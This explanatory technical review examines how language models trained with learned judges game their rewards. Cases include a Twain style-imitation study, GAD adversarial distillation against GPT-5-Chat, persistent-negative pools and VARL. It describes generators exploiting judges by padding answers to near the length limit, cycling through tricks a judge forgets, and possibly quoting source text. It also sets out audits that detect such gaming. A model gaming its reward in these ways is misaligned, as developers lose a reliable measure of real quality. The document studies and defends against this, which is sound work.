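DistilRoBERTa had the widest gap, but Liu and colleagues chose MPNet instead. In pilot runs, DistilRoBERTa's rewards rarely exceeded 0.2. If every story scores near the bottom of the scale, a slightly better imitation gets hardly more reward than a poor one, so GRPO has little to learn from.

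That is a sensible reason, but DistilRoBERTa may have given low scores because the stories did not sound like Twain. A developer who picks the judge that gives high scores more readily may be picking the one that is easier to game. To find out, the developer could collect stories that one judge scored high and the other low, and ask readers which score was right.

### The obfuscation test

Liu and colleagues also tried a classifier with 1 billion parameters as a judge and found, using an obfuscation test, that it was overfitted. They report this in only one sentence, but the test is useful for any judge of style.

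An obfuscation test hides a text's subject while keeping as much of its style as possible. A program might replace names, places and topic words with neutral ones, or a model might paraphrase the content. The auditor then measures the judge's accuracy again. Suppose the judge identifies Twain's passages 95% of the time, but only 60% of the time once "Jim", "raft" and "Mississippi" are gone. Most of its success came from those words, and a generator could get a high score by setting every story on a river. If accuracy falls only to 90%, the judge relies mostly on something else, such as sentence rhythm or dialogue.

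Held-out passages from the same book would not reveal this problem, because they mention Jim and the raft too. The test also has a weakness, because disguising a text can damage its style. A paraphrase may remove Twain's dialect, which depends on particular words. Some loss of accuracy is therefore normal, and the auditor needs a comparison, such as how much accuracy human readers lose on the same disguised passages.

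Liu and colleagues report an obfuscation result only for the classifier, but their similarity judges needed the test as well. In the revised version, they concede that the score may still reflect matching words and meanings, because the underlying model was built for search.

### From similarity to reward

The December version converted similarity to reward with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, of steepness 6. The reference points were the chosen judge's two averages, 0.048 for different authors and 0.628 for the same author. With the distance between them as the unit and the centre of the curve halfway along it, a similarity of s gives

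u = (s − 0.048) / (0.628 − 0.048)

style reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−6(u − 0.5)))

| Similarity s | Style reward |
|---|---|
| 0.048 (different-author mean) | 0.05 |
| 0.200 | 0.19 |
| 0.338 (halfway) | 0.50 |
| 0.500 | 0.84 |
| 0.628 (same-author mean) | 0.95 |
| 0.800 | 0.99 |
| 1.000 | 1.00 |

The reward rises by 0.45 between the halfway point and the same-author mean, but by less than 0.05 over the same distance beyond that mean. A generator whose stories are already as close to Twain as Twain's books are to one another therefore gains little from exaggerating his habits. Without the rescaling, the steepness of 6 would apply directly to s, and the reward would be 0.85 at the same-author mean and could still rise to 0.98.

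Such a ceiling discourages exaggeration, but it doesn't distinguish real style from a trick. If a story can reach 0.628 just by mentioning rivers, it earns the same 0.95 as a story with real style.

GRPO can also undo the ceiling. Suppose four stories differ only in style, with rewards of 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996. The original method divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The most exaggerated story then receives as strong a push as if the scores had been far apart. A developer who relies on a ceiling should leave out that division, or make sure that the other parts of the reward vary enough to outweigh the differences in style.

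In the revised version, Liu and colleagues dropped the curve and used the raw similarity as the style reward:

reward = 0.6 × style + 0.3 × content + 0.1 × completeness

Another language model grades the content. A rule checks completeness by measuring the story's length and requiring it to end with "THE END". The style term no longer levels off near the same-author mean, so exaggerating the style keeps raising the score past that point.

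Their final evaluation caps the similarity score. It rescales similarity so that 0 marks the 25th percentile of different-author scores and 1 marks the 75th percentile of same-author scores, and it cuts off anything outside that range. For passages of 1,500 words, the appendix puts these points at 0.226 and 0.816, so stories with similarities of 0.82 and 0.95 both receive a perfect score. The Austen model's scaled scores averaged 0.984, so many of its stories may have reached the cap, and the published scores don't measure how far they exceeded it. Publishing the raw similarities beside the scaled ones would reveal any exaggeration of style.

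### What the score of 0.628 means

The December version reports a final style score of 0.628 for the trained model, which happens to equal the judge's same-author mean. If the score is a raw similarity, the model's stories resemble Twain as closely as one book by an author typically resembles another. If it is a scaled reward, working the formula backwards gives a raw similarity of about 0.39, only a little past the halfway point. (Averaging over stories makes this approximate.)

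Liu and colleagues call the figure a "style reward score" and include it in the weighted sum of rewards, which suggests that it is the scaled measure, though they never say so. If so, the match with 0.628 is a coincidence and the achievement is much more modest. The stories are also about 1,500 words long, and the judge's same-author mean for passages of that length is 0.70, which puts the model even further from Twain's level. Liu and colleagues could have removed the doubt by naming the scale and scoring some real passages by Twain alongside the model's stories.

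### A penalty chosen from the reward curve

Liu and colleagues report in the December version that the generator exploited the judge when β, the weight of the KL penalty, fell below 0.04, but they trained with β = 0.035. That run may have avoided exploitation, because exploitation also depends on how long training lasts. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted much like stopping early, so a threshold for β means little without the number of training steps.

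The missing check is to have an outside judge rate stories from several points in training, with β set above and below 0.04. A drop in those ratings during training at β = 0.035 would have shown that the penalty was too weak.

For the revised version, they tried five penalty values from 0 to 0.005 on the Twain model and chose 0.0005. This is one seventieth of the earlier setting, though the two aren't directly comparable because the judge and the reward formula had changed. They chose it because it gave higher rewards and smoother training, while runs at 0.002 and 0.005 became unstable late in training. Smoother training is a fair reason, but the higher rewards are weak evidence because a looser penalty also makes exploitation easier.

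### One judge in three roles

In both versions, the judge that supplied the training reward also produced the final scores. In the revised version, before reinforcement learning, the generator learned by copying 1,500-word stories that a larger model, GPT-oss-120B, had written in the target styles. Liu and colleagues used the same judge to filter those stories, so any bias in it could shape the examples, the reward and the published result.

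The comparison with other models is hard to interpret because only the trained model was trained against this judge. On Twain, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.962, while GPT-oss-120B scored 0.663 and three other open models scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Its lead combines real gains in style with whatever it learned about what this judge rewards, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes.

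Each version compares several trained judges but uses only one as the reward, so Liu and colleagues could easily have checked for gaming by scoring the finished stories with the others. If MPNet's score rose during training and the scores from StyleDistance and DistilRoBERTa did not, the generator had probably exploited something peculiar to MPNet. Agreement among the judges would be less conclusive, because they all learned from the same pairs and may share errors. Retraining the judge on the generator's newest stories might also correct such errors, though it changes the training itself.

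A smaller concern is that the judge may have been trained on the target books. Liu and colleagues kept the Austen and Hardy novels out of its training data but don't claim to have done the same for the Twain and Dickens novels. The Austen and Hardy pair averaged 0.90 and the Twain and Dickens pair 0.88, so there's no sign that training on the target books raised the scores.

### Ten stories and a constant content score

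The December evaluation used ten prompts with one story each. Ten stories are enough to detect a large difference in average style. If scores vary from story to story with a standard deviation of 0.14, their average has a standard error of about 0.04. But ten stories are far too few to detect collapse. If one story in ten opens with the same line, a sample of ten will contain that line at least twice only about 26% of the time, while a sample of 200 would contain it about 20 times.

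Collapse was a realistic possibility because the revised version uses only 50 plots throughout. Liu and colleagues warn that this may encourage repeated structures that score well, such as similar openings. They keep ten of the plots out of reinforcement learning for evaluation, but the generator had already copied stories written from the same 50. Counting shared openings across a few hundred stories on entirely new plots, before and after training, would have shown whether training increased this repetition. A search for long phrases shared with *Huckleberry Finn* would also catch a generator that achieved its similarity to Twain by quoting him.

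In the December evaluation, the content score was 0.750 for most models, with zero variance. The grader, a language model, is instructed to give a whole number from 1 to 4, which is then divided by 4, so it apparently gave every story from those models a 3. This score can't show that quality held up while style improved, because it would probably have been 0.750 even if quality had fallen. If the grader behaved the same way during training, the content reward had no effect, because a constant reward cancels out in GRPO.

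The instructions included a section on gaming, which required the lowest score for stories that discussed their own evaluation, repeated nonsense or used names such as Tom Sawyer. These rules are reasonable, but a grader that gives every story a 3 may not be applying them. A simple test would have been to grade damaged stories, for example with the paragraphs shuffled or the ending removed. If those also received a 3, the grader needed replacing before training began.

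The revised version widened the scale to run from 0 to 9, with points for grammar, clarity, coherence and concision. The grader must ignore creativity and the quality of the plot, so no part of the reward measures whether the story is good. Rewarding clean grammar also conflicts with rewarding similarity to the book, because Huck Finn narrates in ungrammatical dialect, one of the book's most recognisable features. A story that loses one point for grammar loses 0.03 of the total reward, but a rise of 0.05 in similarity makes up for this, so the style reward can outweigh the grammar penalty.

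Neither version reports ratings by human readers. A modest study would have addressed several of these gaps. Readers who know Twain could compare two stories with the same plot, one from the trained model and one from the model before reinforcement learning, without being told which was which. They would say which sounded more like Twain and, separately, which was the better story, since a generator can come to sound more like Twain while its stories get worse. Including some real passages by Twain would show how well the readers recognise his writing.

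### What a judge's test accuracy predicts

Liu and colleagues chose their judges mainly by how well they separated human authors. For the December version, however, they rejected the judge that did this best because of how it behaved in training. Other studies have examined how well such test results predict the generator that results from training with a judge.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained small language models to answer factual questions, using judges of relevance, factuality and completeness saved at different stages of their own training. The factuality judges' accuracy ranged from 64% to 77%. In all three tasks, judges of moderate accuracy produced the best language models. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate judges lead to overfitting and that moderately accurate ones give more varied rewards.

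The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. It measured the generators with three more learned judges, which were right only 70 to 78% of the time. It also used many moderately accurate judges and few highly accurate ones, so the best run would often come from a moderately accurate judge by luck. The result still shows that choosing the most accurate judge doesn't guarantee the best generator.

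How the developer tests the judge may matter more. Kim and colleagues measured over-optimisation with mathematics problems and compared 16 ways of testing 14 judges. For each way of testing, they calculated r², the share of the variation in over-optimisation that the test scores accounted for.

One test followed an existing benchmark and paired a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from GPT-4. Its r² was 0.03, so it predicted almost nothing. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens (words or pieces of words), while solutions that a model had rewritten step by step averaged 407, so a judge could do well by noticing surface differences such as length. When both solutions came from language models and the wrong one came from a randomly chosen model, r² rose to 0.82. It reached 0.94 when the test used three correct and three wrong solutions from various models and gave credit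 only if a correct solution outscored all the wrong ones.

These figures come from one of the two generators Kim and colleagues tested, and they concern mathematics, which has correct answers, unlike style. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating the measure as a target. One test had an r² close to 0.9 for over-optimisation but only 0.74 for the results of reinforcement learning, while another test exceeded 0.83. The lesson still applies to the Twain judge, because its benchmark compared passages from published books, but in training it scored imitations by a language model. A better benchmark would include imitations of Twain by several models, ranked by readers, so that the judge has to tell good imitations from bad ones.

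*LitBench*, presented at the EACL conference in 2026, shows how much accuracy a writing judge can lose when it moves from judging human stories to judging generated ones. The researchers trained judges on Reddit voters' preferences in 43,827 pairs of stories. The best judge agreed with the voters on 78% of new pairs, against 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general language model in the comparison. The researchers balanced the pairs for length because voters had preferred the longer story in 65% of the original pairs. A judge trained without this balancing agreed with the voters on only 70% of pairs and strongly favoured longer stories.

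The researchers then compared a judge's choices with those of human readers. For each of 40 prompts, they generated 64 stories with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o and had the judge pick the best and worst. Between 10 and 13 readers compared each pair, and they chose the judge's favourite 56.4% of the time. The researchers take this as confirmation that the judge works on new stories, but the support is modest. Guessing would give 50%, and these pairs should have been easy because each contained the judge's first and last choices. Part of the drop from 78% may reflect disagreement among readers or stories of similar quality, so the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing.

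Further tests in the appendix support the same conclusion. On five other writing benchmarks, made up largely of edited text from language models, the judge's accuracy was 47%, 48%, 50%, 54% and 67%. A generator in training produces this kind of text, and a developer who saw only the 78% figure would not have known that the judge could barely rank it. A developer can ask readers to compare a few hundred pairs of the generator's own outputs and measure how often the judge agrees with them, both before using the judge as a reward and at intervals during training.

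## Imitating a chatbot with a frozen or a co-trained judge

Liu and colleagues kept their Twain judge fixed and did not test whether updating it during training would make it harder to game. Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared fixed and updated judges in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), where they trained small open models to answer like GPT-5-Chat, a closed model from OpenAI. They call their method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD).

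Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. A developer who can see the teacher's word probabilities can train the student to match them directly. A closed model returns only text, so developers usually train the student to copy the teacher's answers word by word. Like the chord model that learned only from finished songs, a student trained this way never practises recovering from its own mistakes. In GAD, the student is the generator. It writes its own answers during training, and a discriminator scores them.

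### The training game

Chi and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected one GPT-5-Chat answer to each. Their discriminator starts as a copy of the generator, with an added layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single score, D. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the teacher's answer always counts as the preferred one. The generator tries to raise the same loss that the discriminator tries to lower, which makes the whole procedure a minimax game:

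max over generator, min over discriminator: average of −log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(generator's answer) )

Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2.0 and the generator's scores 0.5. The discriminator then gives the teacher's answer an 82% probability of being the teacher's, and the loss is 0.20. If the generator learns to score 2.0 as well, the probability falls to 50% and the loss rises to 0.69. The discriminator can now lower its loss only by finding another difference between the teacher's answers and the generator's.

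In practice, the generator's reward is D, and GRPO compares eight answers to each prompt. Chi and colleagues keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation and use a very small KL penalty (β = 0.001).

Training begins with a warm-up of one epoch (one pass through the data), in which the generator learns to copy the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's answers from the teacher's. At each step of the next two epochs, the generator writes eight answers per prompt and the discriminator scores them. The algorithm uses those scores to update the generator, then updates the discriminator on the same answers. The whole run takes about 2,400 steps, a third of them in the warm-up.

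The warm-up keeps the generator and discriminator evenly matched. For the main evaluation, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and graded it alongside the model's answer, with a score of 50 meaning the two were equal. The 7-billion-parameter generator scored 50.8 after the full procedure, 49.7 without its own warm-up and 49.0 without the discriminator's. Copying alone scored 49.2, so adversarial training without the discriminator's warm-up did no better than copying alone.

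With the warm-up, all five generators that Chi and colleagues tested beat copying on all four sets of test prompts. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.1 on the main set, slightly above GPT-5-Chat's 51.7. In almost every comparison, human annotators preferred the GAD answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

### What happened when the judge was frozen

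To see what co-training contributed, Chi and colleagues also trained a generator against a frozen judge. They first trained the generator by copying for one epoch, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs. Then they froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. The discriminator had plenty of training, but only on one version of the generator.

After about 300 steps, the generator was gaming the frozen judge with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, near the limit of 1,536. GPT-5-Chat's answers to the main test prompts averaged 329 tokens. Chi and colleagues report that training with the co-trained judge stayed stable to the end, with no sign of gaming.

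They do not explain why the frozen judge rewarded length, but their other results suggest a reason. Generators trained only by copying wrote slightly shorter answers than the teacher, for example 320 tokens against 329 for the 7-billion-parameter model. If the answers in the frozen judge's training data were also a little short, extra length was weak evidence that the teacher had written an answer. The judge could then have kept rewarding length far beyond that of any teacher answer, as in Gao and colleagues' example of longer answers. A co-trained judge would soon have received 600-token answers labelled as the generator's and learned to give them lower scores.

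Answers can also grow longer when there is no judge to game. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) describes students trained to match a teacher's word probabilities directly. With some teachers, the students' answers grew to more than twice the length of the teacher's, and in one setting nearly every answer hit the limit of 7,168 tokens from step 19 on. Growing length is therefore a reason to investigate a judge but doesn't prove gaming. Chi and colleagues' evidence against their frozen judge is stronger because they compared it with a co-trained run, but length is the only symptom they describe. Outside ratings of both runs at several steps would have shown when quality began to fall.

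### How stable was the co-trained version?

For each experiment, Chi and colleagues published results from the saved copy of the generator with the highest GPT-4o score "whose response length is within an acceptable range". They don't say what the range was. They saved a copy every 50 steps, so they had about 30 to choose from in the adversarial phase alone. A length limit is useful only if some copies might fall outside it, and excluding those copies removes from the results the abnormal lengths that would reveal gaming.

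The claim of stability therefore rests on the one comparison that tracks length throughout training. By Chi and colleagues' own settings, the adversarial phase lasts about 1,600 steps, not the thousands they describe. That is still five times as long as training stayed stable with the frozen judge, so the advantage of co-training looks real, though it may not hold as well for other generators or longer runs.

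Even the selected copies wrote longer answers than the teacher. These are average lengths in tokens on the main test set, where GPT-5-Chat averaged 329:

| Generator | Before distillation | Copying only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 334 | 329 | 372 |
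| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 329 | 320 | 395 |

Chi and colleagues write that GAD preserves the original model's distribution of lengths. But on the main test set, which comes from the same source as the training prompts, all five average lengths rose by 11% to 36%. The averages stayed close to the original on one of the other test sets, which has 80 open-ended questions.

A reward for resembling GPT-5-Chat should not favour answers a third longer than GPT-5-Chat's, so the co-trained judge may have allowed a milder form of the same exploitation. The extra length may also have raised the published scores, because GPT-4o was told to rate the "level of detail". *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that good results do not require the extra length. Its modified version of GAD cut the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator from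 396 tokens to 336, while the generator's score, given by a different language model, rose from 46.05 to 47.36.

Chi and colleagues could resolve most of this by publishing the length and outside score of every saved copy. Fixing the acceptable range before training would also help, because nobody could then adjust it to suit the best-scoring copy.

### Shared phrases and a toy experiment

A generator could please a discriminator by reusing the teacher's stock phrases. Chi and colleagues looked for this by counting n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both the generator's answer and the teacher's. They combined the counts into an F1 score:

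F1 = 2 × shared n-grams / (n-grams in the generator's answer + n-grams in the teacher's answer)

The 14-billion-parameter generator trained by copying overlapped more with GPT-5-Chat than the GAD version did, but had a lower GPT-4o score. Chi and colleagues conclude that a model trained by copying memorises local wording, while one trained with GAD learns the teacher's overall style.

The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, although length accounts for some of the difference. Suppose the teacher's answer has 330 n-grams and each generator's answer shares 66 of them. An answer with 320 n-grams gets an F1 of 0.20, while one with 440 gets 0.17 because it is longer. The measurement doesn't support the second half, because low overlap can't show that a text has the teacher's style. It also can't rule out collapse, because a generator that opened every answer with the same sentence could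 still have low overlap with the teacher.

Chi and colleagues also ran a toy experiment relevant to collapse. The teacher was a distribution over the digits 0 to 9 with several peaks, and the student could represent only a single bell-shaped curve. When the student was trained by copying, it spread its probability across all the digits, including ones between the peaks. When it was trained with GAD, it concentrated on a region it could reach and left out the rest, which researchers call mode-seeking behaviour.

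They count mode-seeking as an advantage, because a small model does better to imitate part of a large model's behaviour well than all of it badly. That makes sense when users want one good answer, but it is a risk for creative writing, where a generator that settles on one of the teacher's many ways to begin a story has started to collapse. The toy student had to choose one peak because its curve couldn't have two. A language model can produce many kinds of answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety it would lose. Counting how many of GAD's answers share an opening, and comparing that with the same count for the teacher, would give a direct estimate.

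### What an ideal co-trained judge measures

Co-training protects against tricks that a fixed judge would keep rewarding, but it also changes the reward after every step. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) work out what a perfect discriminator would reward at each moment.

Take one prompt with a finite number of possible answers. Let τ(y) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the generator does. The discriminator receives two answers, i and j, one from each. The teacher wrote i and the generator wrote j with probability τ(i)q(j), and the reverse has probability τ(j)q(i). The odds that i is the teacher's are therefore

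τ(i)q(j) / τ(j)q(i)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, those odds equal e raised to the power r(i) − r(j), where r is the discriminator's score. Taking logarithms of both gives

r(i) − r(j) = log( τ(i) / q(i) ) − log( τ(j) / q(j) )

This holds for every pair of answers, so the ideal score is

r(y) = log( τ(y) / q(y) ) + a constant for the prompt

The score measures how much more often the teacher gives an answer than the generator does. It does not measure quality, and it depends on the generator as much as on the teacher. If the generator matched the teacher perfectly, every answer to a prompt would score the same and the reward would vanish.

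Ma and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the generator currently does the opposite. A scores log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and B scores log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, a gap of 2.77. Suppose that recent past versions of the generator gave A and B equally often, and that half of the discriminator's examples of generated text come from them. A then makes up 35% of the mixture and B 65%, so A scores log(0.8/0.35) = 0.83 and B scores log(0.2/0.65) = −1.18, a gap of 2.01. A still scores higher, but the reward responds less to the generator's latest change.

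In this example, the smaller gap would not change the generator's training. GAD divides by the group's standard deviation, so a group with four answers of each kind gets advantages of +1 and −1 with either gap. As Ma and colleagues point out, old outputs affect training only when they change the order or relative spacing of the scores in a group, and the relative spacing can change only if there are at least three different scores.

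Older outputs also have a drawback. Suppose training carries the generator in the example past the teacher's mix, to 95% A. A discriminator trained only on fresh outputs now scores B 1.56 points above A, which corrects the overshoot but may set off another swing. If half of its examples still come from the older 50–50 mix, the reward is steadier but out of date, and A still scores 0.42 points above B even though the generator already produces it too often. Ma and colleagues prove that old outputs make the reward more accurate overall when they reduce random error by more than they add bias, but the theorem assumes this condition and gives developers no way to check whether a particular run meets it.

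### Tricks that come back

A real discriminator can also forget. Suppose a generator starts to end every answer with a compliment to the user, the discriminator learns to give such endings lower scores, and the generator drops them. New outputs no longer contain the compliment, so later updates can gradually erase what the discriminator learned about it, and the compliment may work again.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports this in a model trained on mathematics problems. The judge compares the model's answer with an expert's and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. When the judge was trained only on current outputs, the reward it gave began to swing widely after about 300 steps, as the model cycled through a fixed set of tricks. The judge eventually resorted to declaring ties, which left the model with nothing to learn from. The resulting model solved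 35.4% of test problems, compared with 41.3% when half of the judge's examples came from a store of all past outputs. Neither score depended on a judge's assessment.

The same remedy worked less well for poetry. The generator's and judge's scores still oscillated with the store in place, although the outside evaluation improved overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the oscillation may reflect several equally good styles of poem, and leave open how to distinguish that from harmful instability.

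Ma and colleagues' pool holds 4,096 comparisons, enough for the last 16 steps, so it can't prevent the return of a trick that the generator gave up 100 steps earlier. *Escaping the Verifier* keeps all past examples. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a discriminator to separate a model's correct answers from human ones. It combines the two approaches, taking half of its examples from the newest outputs and half from a random sample of all outputs so far.

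Even the short pool improved the trained models in Ma and colleagues' experiments. They repeated GAD with two generators and replaced half of the discriminator's fresh comparisons with pooled ones, keeping the total amount of discriminator training the same. Three language models graded the answers to four sets of prompts. The pooled version scored higher in all 24 combinations of generator, grader and prompt set, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points. Ma and colleagues caution that these are not 24 independent tests, because the combinations share prompts and answers.

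### Readings below chance

They also tracked how well the discriminator worked on outputs it had not yet trained on. Before each update, they measured the share of pairs in which it scored the teacher's answer above a new answer from the generator. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Accuracy on fresh outputs | GAD | With pooled outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over the run | 0.087 | 0.068 |
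| Lowest reading | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Readings below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

A reading near 0.5 is ambiguous, because the generator may imitate the teacher very well or the discriminator may have become useless. A reading of 0.414 means that the imitation outscored the original in 59% of pairs. Good imitation cannot explain a reading clearly below 0.5, since even a perfect copy of the teacher would score higher only half of the time. The generator's answers must have some feature that the discriminator overrates, and the reward at that step is pushing the generator toward more of it.

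Some of the dips below 0.5 may be noise. If each reading is computed from 256 pairs, the size of the discriminator's batch, its standard error near 0.5 is about 0.03. The pooled version's low of 0.461 would then be compatible with a true value of 0.5, while GAD's low of 0.414 probably would not. Both are still far below the usual level of about 0.9, so something briefly went wrong in each run.

The drop from six dips to one comes from a single run of each version, with 748 updates, and neighbouring readings are not independent. The two discriminators were also paired with different generators, so the smoother record could come from either the discriminator or the generator. To compare the discriminators alone, Ma and colleagues had the final version of each score the same 1,024 answers. The two discriminators' rankings within each group of eight answers had an average correlation of 0.80.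 The pool had therefore changed what the discriminator rewarded, but this doesn't show that the change caused the better results.

The measure takes almost no extra computation, because training already produces the scores it needs. It would be just as useful with a frozen judge. Chi and colleagues could have plotted how often their frozen discriminator scored the teacher above the current generator. A fall below 0.5 would have warned them even if no one had noticed that the answers had grown long.

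This average is less informative about progress. A value near 0.9 means that the discriminator could usually tell the generator from GPT-5-Chat, even though other language models graded the two models' answers fairly similarly. It does not show whether readers would care about the difference the discriminator found.

### Groups with scores too close to rank

A discriminator can rank all of these pairs correctly and still give the generator a poor training signal. It learns to score the teacher's answer above the generator's answers, but GRPO uses only the differences in score among the generator's answers. Cui and colleagues show that the training loss can shrink those differences.

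Suppose the teacher's answer scores 3 and two answers from the generator score 0 and 2. The losses are 0.05 and 0.31, averaging 0.18. If both answers scored 1 instead, their mean score would be the same but the average loss would fall to 0.13. For any mean score, the average loss is lowest when all the generator's answers score the same.

When scores are close together, dividing by the standard deviation gives tiny differences as much weight as large ones. This could also happen with stories near the ceiling of the Twain reward. If four answers score 2.00, 2.02, 2.04 and 2.06, scoring errors slightly larger than 0.01 in opposite directions can swap two neighbours, so the generator may learn from an order that is mostly noise.

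Cui and colleagues examined 192,000 groups of eight answers from a GAD run of 1,500 steps. They called a group flat if the standard deviation of its scores was less than 15% of the standard deviation across all groups at that step. About 8.5% of groups were flat, and the share was nearly the same early, midway and late in the run. With a limit of 25%, about 15% were flat. The top answer stayed on top in 87% of groups with 5% noise added to the advantages, and in 80% with 10% noise. In a test on another generator, doubling the group size lowered the share of flat groups only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

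The remedy adds a second term to the discriminator's loss, which pulls the sorted scores in each group toward the spacing of a bell curve. A further step widens the larger differences before GRPO uses them. With these changes, fewer than 2% of groups were flat, and all of them consisted of eight identical answers. The top answer now kept its place in 94% of groups with 5% noise and in 91% with 10% noise.

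Spreading the scores further apart makes a ranking more stable but doesn't make it correct. The new term pushes scores apart even when all eight answers are equally good, and the noise test compares the discriminator's ranking only with itself. Tests that no learned judge scored provide better evidence. On 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator solved 46.4% before distillation, 44.0% after ordinary GAD and 49.6% with the remedy. The drop after GAD is small enough to be chance, but GAD had raised the same generator's chat score by four points without improving its mathematics. Human annotators also preferred the answers from the modified version.

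The share of flat groups is worth recording alongside accuracy on fresh outputs. If it rises, the auditor should read some of the flat groups, because the rise can have two causes that need different treatment. If the answers are nearly identical, the generator is collapsing, but if they differ in ways a reader would notice, the judge has stopped distinguishing them.

### Checking for memorisation when the judge is a language model

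None of these measures shows whether the discriminator has memorised the teacher's answers. Accuracy on fresh outputs tests new text from the generator, but after the first epoch the discriminator has already trained on every teacher answer in the data and could be recognising them individually. Karras and colleagues' overfitting ratio tests for this by comparing scores on training and held-out examples, but it needs some adjustment for chatbots.

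The first difficulty is that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a free constant for every prompt. Teacher answers to one set of prompts may score higher on average than answers to another set for no meaningful reason. An auditor can remove the constant by using margins, where the margin for a prompt is the teacher's score minus the average score of the generator's answers to the same prompt:

ratio = (mean training margin − mean held-out margin) / mean training margin

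If the discriminator's margin averages 3.0 on training prompts and 2.4 on held-out ones, the ratio is 0.2, meaning the margin is a fifth smaller on held-out prompts.

GAD and *Right in the Right Way* also use only one reference answer per prompt. Over three epochs, GAD's discriminator trains on the same teacher answer three times, while the answers paired with it keep changing during the adversarial phase. This makes the reference easy to memorise. Held-out prompts can't isolate memorisation because both the question and the answer are new, so a smaller margin could come from unfamiliar subject matter. When the teacher is a chatbot, the developer can request second answers to some of the training prompts and keep them out of training. If these score clearly lower than the first answers, the discriminator has memorised particular texts. This test isn't possible with human essays, because the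 writer produced only one.

Earlier training can also contaminate the held-out set. Cai and colleagues took their reference poems from the Poetry Foundation's collection, which is on the public web, so the language model may have been trained on many of them before the experiment began. A judge built from that model could recognise famous poems even in the held-out set, and the ratio could be close to zero even if the judge relied on that recognition. The risk is lower when Qwen2.5 is used with GPT-5-Chat's answers as references, because Qwen2.5 is older than GPT-5. For other references, a developer can give the model the first half of a held-out text and measure how much of the second half it reproduces. References written after the model's training data ended are safer still.

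The hardest problem to detect comes from starting the judge as a copy of the generator. If the underlying model is insensitive to some fault, such as a stale joke, the judge starts out insensitive to it too. It fails to penalize the fault in training and held-out examples alike, so the ratio stays low. Co-training may not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and generator that adapt to each other can settle into a new form of gaming that is harder to detect.

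Using a larger judge did not improve results for Chi and colleagues. Their generator with 3 billion parameters scored 48.9 with a judge of its own size and 47.8 with one of 7 billion, perhaps because the larger judge beat the generator too easily. Cai and colleagues used a single model as both generator and judge, which solved 41.3% of the mathematics problems, compared with 39.4% for two separate models. The setup that trains best may therefore be the one in which the judge is least independent.

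A developer can keep the matched judge for training and use unrelated models for the audit. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes such an audit, which trains classifiers to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The classifiers are built on RoBERTa and DistilBERT, two small language models that take no part in the distillation. One classifier receives only the prompt and should do no better than chance, because teacher and student answered the same prompts. If it does better, the test data contain a clue unrelated to the answers, and the other classifiers' results can't be trusted until someone removes it.

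## Story writing with a judge trained on human stories

A discriminator trained on human stories can push a language model toward the range of styles that people use, but sounding human doesn't make a story good. In *Right in the Right Way*, published in July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT therefore paired a discriminator with a separate reward for quality. They call the method VARL ("verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning") and tested it on stories, bug fixes and a puzzle that lets the model cheat.

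### Multiplying two rewards

VARL multiplies two numbers:

reward = task reward × D

The task reward is 1 if the output passes a check and 0 if it fails. D is the discriminator's probability that the output came from the human examples. For code, the check is a set of tests. For stories, another language model compares the generated story with a person's story for the same prompt, and the output passes if the model picks the generated one. The "verifiable" part of the story reward is therefore also a learned judge that the generator can game.

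Damani and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the generator writes four stories for one prompt, each story's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of the four.

| Story | Preferred to the human story? | D | Product | Advantage | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.075 | 1.1 | +0.125 |
| 2 | yes | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.425 | 1.6 | +0.625 |
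| 3 | no | 0.9 | 0 | −0.175 | 0.9 | −0.075 |
| 4 | no | 0.3 | 0 | −0.175 | 0.3 | −0.675 |

Story 1 won its comparison, but the discriminator rates it as probably machine-made. Adding the rewards makes such stories more likely, whereas multiplying them makes such stories less likely and removes the need to choose a weight for each reward.

This works only if the discriminator's score is never negative. If the reward used the logarithm of the odds, log(D / (1 − D)), story 1 would earn −2.2 and the losing stories would earn 0, so the generator would earn more by losing. Damani and colleagues compared four versions of the score and chose D itself because it always lies between 0 and 1.

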